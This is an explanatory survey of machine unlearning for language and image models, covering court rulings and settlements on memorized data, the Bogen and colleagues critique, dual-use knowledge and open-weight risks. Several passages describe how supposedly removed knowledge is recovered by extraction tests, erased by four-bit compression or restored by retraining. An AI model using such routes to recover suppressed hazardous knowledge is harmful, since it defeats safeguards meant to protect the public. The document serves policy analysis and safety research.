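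The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. Model weights could therefore count as articles in principle. But she held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" isn't an infringing copy, as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

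The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court found that a particular model had memorized particular texts, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. Her ruling isn't evidence that image generators never memorize, and a court could rule differently on a model that demonstrably does. When she later allowed an appeal, she also wanted the order to state that the court hadn't decided the abandoned training claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

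Getty argues on appeal that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, as Tobitt (2025) reports in the trade publication *Press Gazette*. Under the British statute, an imported article can be infringing if making it in the country would have infringed copyright. If the court accepts Getty's reading, liability under English law would depend on how a model was made. Removing memorized photographs would then achieve little, and a developer would need a license for the photographs or a model trained without them.

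Hogan Lovells lists the appeals in both the Munich and London cases as pending. Both sides in the Munich case had suggested referring the questions about EU copyright law to the EU's highest court, but the Munich court chose to decide them itself. Courts elsewhere in Europe therefore needn't follow its view of memorization.

### The files in the Anthropic settlement

In the United States, the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required Anthropic to destroy files but not to change its models. A group of authors had sued the company over books it downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a broad exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded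 from two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence.

Destroying a training file doesn't affect a model that has already trained on it. It can make later unlearning harder, because most methods need the forget set. Under the settlement, a novelist whose book was among the files gets money, and the pirated copy is destroyed. The settlement doesn't require anyone to remove passages from the book that a model has memorized.

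### Matching legal duties to technical steps

The table lists each duty, what it applies to, and a technical step that could meet it. The steps are engineering judgments, because few of these sources prescribe a method.

| Legal source | Duty | Object | Step that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erase personal data about the person, unless an exception applies | Training records, and the model if it contains the data | Delete the records and retrain without any source of the data. A filter may be accepted where retraining is disproportionate |
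| *Google v CNIL* | Stop showing certain links for a person's name in the EU | Search results | Output suppression |
| Order after unlawful training, as described by the EDPB | Erase data or, if proportionate, the model | Dataset, model or both | Data deletion, retraining or destruction |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Delete personal information collected from the consumer | Records, and AI systems capable of outputting it | Retraining. It is unsettled whether unlearning or a filter would do |
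| FTC settlements | Destroy models built with improperly obtained data | The model, whatever it has memorized | Destruction, then training on lawful data if the company wants a replacement |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them in Germany | Memorized text and outputs | Removal of the memorized text, plus a filter for outputs |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | None for the weights, subject to appeal | – | – |
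| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Destroy the pirated files | Downloaded books and copies of them | File deletion |

No entry requires data removal in the technical sense. Retraining appears often because it is the obvious way to produce a model with a lawful history, but an authority that cares about what the model contains would still have to test the retrained model. The FTC settlements come closest because they allow no benefit from the data, but they do this by having the model destroyed.

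Neither data protection nor copyright law requires removing a model's knowledge of a whole subject. Article 17 of the GDPR can cover everything a model contains about one person, and copyright can cover a long passage regardless of where the model learned it. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, so a publisher can't use it to have the fact that Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and Hermione removed from a model. A demand to remove knowledge of dangerous virology would need a different legal basis.

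Courts may eventually settle which of these duties apply to models, but a ruling can't establish that an unlearning technique works. The Munich court heard evidence that a model had output lyrics, but it didn't have to decide whether they could be removed from the parameters. In London, much of the technical dispute went undecided because Getty dropped its claims. If a court orders an operator to remove a text and no unlearning method passes a credible test, the operator can still retrain the model without the text or take the model out of service.

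## The policy critique of unlearning and the replies to it

Bogen and colleagues wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* to dispute the idea, often found in policy briefs and news stories, that unlearning is a single remedy for privacy complaints, copyright claims and dangerous knowledge. Its more than 30 authors include lawyers, policy researchers and several people who develop or test unlearning methods, such as Ken Liu and Eleni Triantafillou. They found 810 papers on unlearning by early December 2024, over half of them from that year.

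Critics mainly object that people treat data removal and output suppression as interchangeable. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly combines data removal with knowledge removal by defining the aim as eliminating both undesirable data influence and the associated capabilities. Deleting one of 500 documents that state a fact would achieve only data removal.

Bogen and colleagues classify methods like gradient ascent as output suppression, even when a developer uses them to remove knowledge, because these methods don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. This seems fair, since testers have recovered hidden answers from many models treated with these methods.

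### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do. The first is that suppressing an output is no substitute for removing data. Someone who never agreed to the use of her records may not care what the model outputs, and a filter does not address her objection. In other cases a filter may be enough, depending on the law and on whether ordinary users or only determined attackers could extract the information.

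Removing data doesn't guarantee that related outputs stop, either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model might still generate because it has learned from other phone numbers. This is possible but hardly matters in practice, because a model that outputs the right area code followed by seven random digits has a one in ten million chance of producing the deleted number. The objection is much stronger for content that other documents describe or imply.

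A third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose an operator retrains a model without one man's medical records. The training data still covers many similar people, so a user who types in the man's address and other details may get a correct guess about his health. A certificate of removal would be valid, but he may object to the guess as much as he would to a leak of his records. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when someone uses them to build a profile.

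Controlling a model's outputs also doesn't control what people do with them. Bogen and colleagues compare this to software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer can change the scores, but not how a magistrate uses them to decide on bail.

Finally, unlearning can have side effects. Deleting some facts from the training data might change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones. To stop a model from drawing anything too similar to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice that don't infringe anyone's rights.

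Another drawback of filters is that they must recognize what they block. A system that never shows Spider-Man probably needs a component trained on pictures of him. Similarly, Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could find and remove copies from its platform.

### Mickey Mouse from openly licensed pictures

The best illustration in the paper is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which allow other people to reuse them. The training data contains no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs in which he appears, such as snapshots from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw a figure that closely resembles him.

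Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as equivalent to a model retrained without any of Disney's own pictures. Such retraining would comply with a request to remove those pictures, yet the model could still draw the character.

This example doesn't show how often this happens, and no court has decided whether the image infringes copyright. It also doesn't show that a model can produce a character absent from its training data, because CommonCanvas was trained on photographs of him. The problem was the choice of pictures to exclude. A stricter search might have prevented it, just as stricter deletion greatly reduced the number of deleted passages that the language models of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could complete. But a stricter search would also have removed holiday photographs that people had willingly shared.

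### Who decides what belongs in the forget set

Suppose a man asks an operator to remove all pictures of him from an image generator's training data. The operator could delete only the pictures that show him alone, or also delete family photographs, or also delete every street scene with him in the background. Each choice produces a different forget set and a different retrained model. His relatives might want the family photographs to stay.

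The same problem arises with Spider-Man. If an operator deleted every copyrighted picture of him that a search found but kept photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween, the model might still learn to draw him. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colors red and blue would probably prevent this, but it would ruin the model.

Some safety choices are fairly easy. Bogen and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as something a developer might reasonably exclude. They contrast this with high-school chemistry, which can be used to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Few people would want a model that knew no chemistry, so somebody has to draw a line between the two.

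Experiments can inform this choice, for example by measuring how much knowledge survives under each possible boundary and what else the model loses, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filters. But experiments can't determine how much inconvenience to virologists is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. That is a policy choice, and developers usually make it at present.

The choice also affects how researchers judge unlearning methods. A benchmark's retrained model depends on what someone chose to leave out of its training data, so a method can match that model perfectly and still remove too much or too little for someone who would have left out different data.

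### Retraining as evidence in a copyright dispute

In the United States, an artist who sues over an AI-generated picture has to prove that the defendant copied her work, and independent creation is a defense. An AI company might therefore retrain its model without her picture, show that the new model still produces a similar image, and argue that her picture wasn't the cause.

Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the remaining data may include other copies of her picture or works based on it. Suppose the training data contains ten copies and any two are enough for the model to reproduce the picture. The company could delete eight and get the same output, even though the model learned the picture entirely from her work. It would have to find and delete every copy and adaptation before it could use the result as evidence for its case.

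The artist might instead show that the retrained model produces something quite different. Bogen and colleagues find this more convincing but still flawed, because chance in training may explain a difference between one original model and one retrained model.

More training runs would solve this second problem. If 90 of 100 models trained with her picture reproduced it and only two of 100 trained without it did, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. But so many runs would be as impractical for a large commercial model as Zhang and colleagues' memorization experiments, and they wouldn't help with leftover copies, which would be in the data for every run. Even after a perfect experiment, the court would still have to decide whether the pictures are similar enough to infringe, and there is no formula for that.

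### What safety policy expected of unlearning

Bogen and colleagues also criticize policymakers' hopes for unlearning as a safety measure. One of their examples is the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), prepared for an international summit in Seoul. According to the report, unlearning can help remove capabilities that would help people make explosives and biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.

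The same passage, however, says that a model should ideally be unable to show the unwanted behavior even after an attack, a small amount of further training, or a switch to another language. It also warns that existing methods often fail to unlearn robustly and may damage useful knowledge. The critique is right that "remove" is used loosely, but the 2024 report had already acknowledged much of the practical problem.

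Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists unlearning as one of 17 technical safeguards. It describes unlearning algorithms as meant to suppress harmful capabilities, and in the next sentence as a targeted way of removing them, which is the confusion that Bogen and colleagues complain about. Overall, the report concludes that unlearning can make models substantially safer while limiting some legitimate uses, but that it has been difficult to do robustly. Its assessment of filtering training data is somewhat more favorable. Because no single safeguard is reliable, it suggests combining several, such as safety training, filters and monitoring.

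Codes of practice mostly leave the choice of technique to developers. The 2026 report summarizes the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, whose guidance for the most advanced models covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. It also lists the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, with measures such as security controls, prompt filters, monitoring and halting development. Neither summary mentions unlearning.

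### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

A more fundamental objection is that removing dangerous knowledge may not remove the ability to do harm. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning is much more limited as a way to control what a model can do than as a way to remove data. They say that knowledge is often a specific fact or pattern, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of which may be harmless. A model that has lost a particular hacking method might therefore work it out again from basic programming concepts.

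Much of this knowledge is also useful. Security professionals, for instance, need details of software vulnerabilities. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without these details may not recognize similar vulnerabilities in new situations. It could then write insecure code without noticing.

Bogen and colleagues add that harm depends on who is using the model. One person may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule but need help with a difficult step. Another may need only one missing detail about a chemical reaction, which is harmless on its own and might come up in a student's homework. A model that receives only the same question from all three can't refuse the first two and help the student. Limiting a model to beneficial work doesn't always avoid the problem either, because a system for designing drugs is supposed to reduce the expertise its users need.

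These arguments show that unlearning can't guarantee safety, but they don't show how often a model could rebuild a dangerous skill, and Barez and colleagues report no experiment in which one did. Experiments with invented families and coded cities show that a model may keep enough information to infer a missing fact, but that is much simpler than planning an attack. Barez and colleagues also speculate, without an experiment, that a model that has unlearned one way of making a chemical might find another that is harder to detect.

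Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were better at learning to refuse medical questions, which is some evidence against the concern about blind spots. But refusing a question is easier than finding a flaw in a program, so the concern may still be justified for computer security.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy and legal compliance the most promising use of unlearning, because the operator has specific data to remove. But they note that handling removal requests one after another can gradually damage a model, and nobody has a practical way to certify removal from an ordinary large language model.

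The dual-use argument is strongest for knowledge that a lot of other knowledge depends on. In 2024, Liu described a range of difficulty in unlearning, from car accidents in Palo Alto, to Biden being the US president, to the sun rising every day. A model can forget a local accident without much consequence, but if it forgets that the sun rises, it will contradict itself or lose a lot of other knowledge too. Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon may fall anywhere in this range, so the argument doesn't apply equally to all of it.

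### When reasonable effort is enough

Many of these objections assume that unlearning has to be perfect, but the law often requires less. Even the European ruling on search engines accepted measures that "seriously discourage" people from reaching the links in question. Bogen and colleagues agree that perfect guarantees may be unnecessary in some areas of law. They suggest that a regulator might consider whether a company took reasonable steps, and decide against a massive fine if it removed the specified data and tried to suppress related information, even if the model still produces something similar.

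Liu makes a similar point by separating two reasons for unlearning. Some people want to withdraw their data, which may require proof that the operator has complied. Others want to correct a model that has learned something undesirable. Correction would benefit from a formal guarantee but doesn't require one, since developers already release models they consider safe enough.

To handle withdrawn data, Liu suggests that lawmakers could require companies to retrain their models periodically and set deadlines that the companies can afford to meet. He also proposes paying people for their data so that they don't want it back. Payment might satisfy a novelist, but it won't restore the privacy of someone whose phone number has been exposed.

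The reply is weaker where the law does not accept effort as an excuse, as with the European duty to erase personal data once that duty applies. It is also weaker for catastrophic risks, because if someone uses the model to build a weapon, the harm is the same whether or not the developer tried to remove that knowledge from it.

Someone also has to decide which efforts are reasonable. A model can pass simple tests after unlearning and still retain the knowledge it was supposed to lose, so a sensible standard would include attempts to extract that knowledge. Bogen and colleagues expect such tests to matter in privacy cases.

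### Making misuse more difficult

Unlearning might be worthwhile as a safety measure even if it only makes misuse harder. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps that a user can't manage without help, and a model gives good advice on each step 95% of the time. The user gets good advice on all ten about 60% of the time. If partial unlearning lowers the model's reliability to 80% per step, that figure falls to about 11%.

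That calculation assumes that the user gets only one try at each step. If he can recognize bad advice and ask once more, with the same chance of a good answer, his overall chance rises to about 66%. Partial unlearning should therefore help most where mistakes take a long time to discover, as in a laboratory, and least where a computer can check each attempt immediately, as it often can with code for a cyberattack.

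Unlearning also achieves little if the user can find the missing advice with a search engine or switch to an equally capable model that still has it.

### Models that anyone can download

The best argument for changing the model itself is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Bogen and colleagues note that someone who builds a service with such a model can add filters. But someone who wants to misuse the model won't add them.

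Policy papers on open-weight models therefore still support research on unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a priority. It also notes that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, so a capability that a company now keeps behind filters may soon be available without them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on how to release open-weight models, describes unlearning as an important frontier that is still at an early stage and technically demanding.

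However, people who download a model can also change it, which makes unlearning less secure where it is most needed. They may even undo it by accident when they compress the model to run on a smaller computer, often by storing each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under four-bit compression, and offers a new method that did better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The problem may be fixable, but a developer who tests only the uncompressed model wouldn't discover it.

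Deliberate retraining is harder to prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any method applied after training can remove some kinds of knowledge. It also describes proposals to give models specific false beliefs about dangerous procedures instead of trying to remove their knowledge. Such a model could mislead a safety officer as well as an attacker who asks the same question.

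The need for protection inside the model is therefore no evidence that unlearning can provide it. Filtering the training data is currently a better option for developers who have not yet trained their model, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were much harder to retrain on the missing subject. Still, the Singapore Consensus warns that some models might enable serious misuse if developers release their weights, even with safeguards in place.

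### Topics that can be separated

Some dangerous knowledge may be easier to isolate than the dual-use argument suggests. Models trained with O'Brien and colleagues' filters scored close to chance on threat-related biology and lost hardly any performance on general tests. Stephen Casper worked on both that study and Barez and colleagues' critique, so a researcher can accept the limits of unlearning and still try to remove knowledge.

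The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. This fits the contrast O'Brien and colleagues drew between scientific facts and tendencies such as rudeness.

Computer security may be an especially hard case, since defenders and attackers study the same vulnerabilities. The filtering experiments by O'Brien, Rathi, Shilov and their colleagues covered biology, medicine and Spanish. None of the experiments tested whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to write secure code, which would test the dual-use argument more directly.

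### What better methods could change

Some of the mismatches would remain however good the technology became, while others describe the weaknesses of current methods. Most combine the two.

| Mismatch | What no unlearning method can change | What better methods could change |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression isn't removal | Hiding an output doesn't undo the use of the data | The cost of removing the data instead |
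| Removal doesn't ensure suppression | A model may learn the same thing from data that stays | How many copies, paraphrases and related documents a search finds |
| A model isn't its outputs | Users can supply information that the model lacks | How reliably tests detect knowledge that remains in the weights |
| Outputs aren't their uses | The same answer can help a student or an attacker | How much help the model gives a typical attacker |
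| Side effects | Facts that imply the target have to go too | Damage to knowledge that doesn't imply the target |

Bogen and colleagues also predict that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve significantly soon. This has held up fairly well for methods that change a finished model. In November 2026, Anthropic's researchers could still recover supposedly removed knowledge from many unlearned models. Most of the progress has come from methods that a developer has to apply during training, such as better filters. These methods don't help with a model already in use.

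Their claim that removal applies to particular pieces of training data, and can't target general patterns a model has learned across many of them, now looks too strong. Shilov and colleagues' method of confining a topic to removable parameters came close to targeting such patterns, since it worked without a label on every document about the topic. They tested it only on small models, so nobody knows whether it would also work for dangerous skills in a large commercial model.
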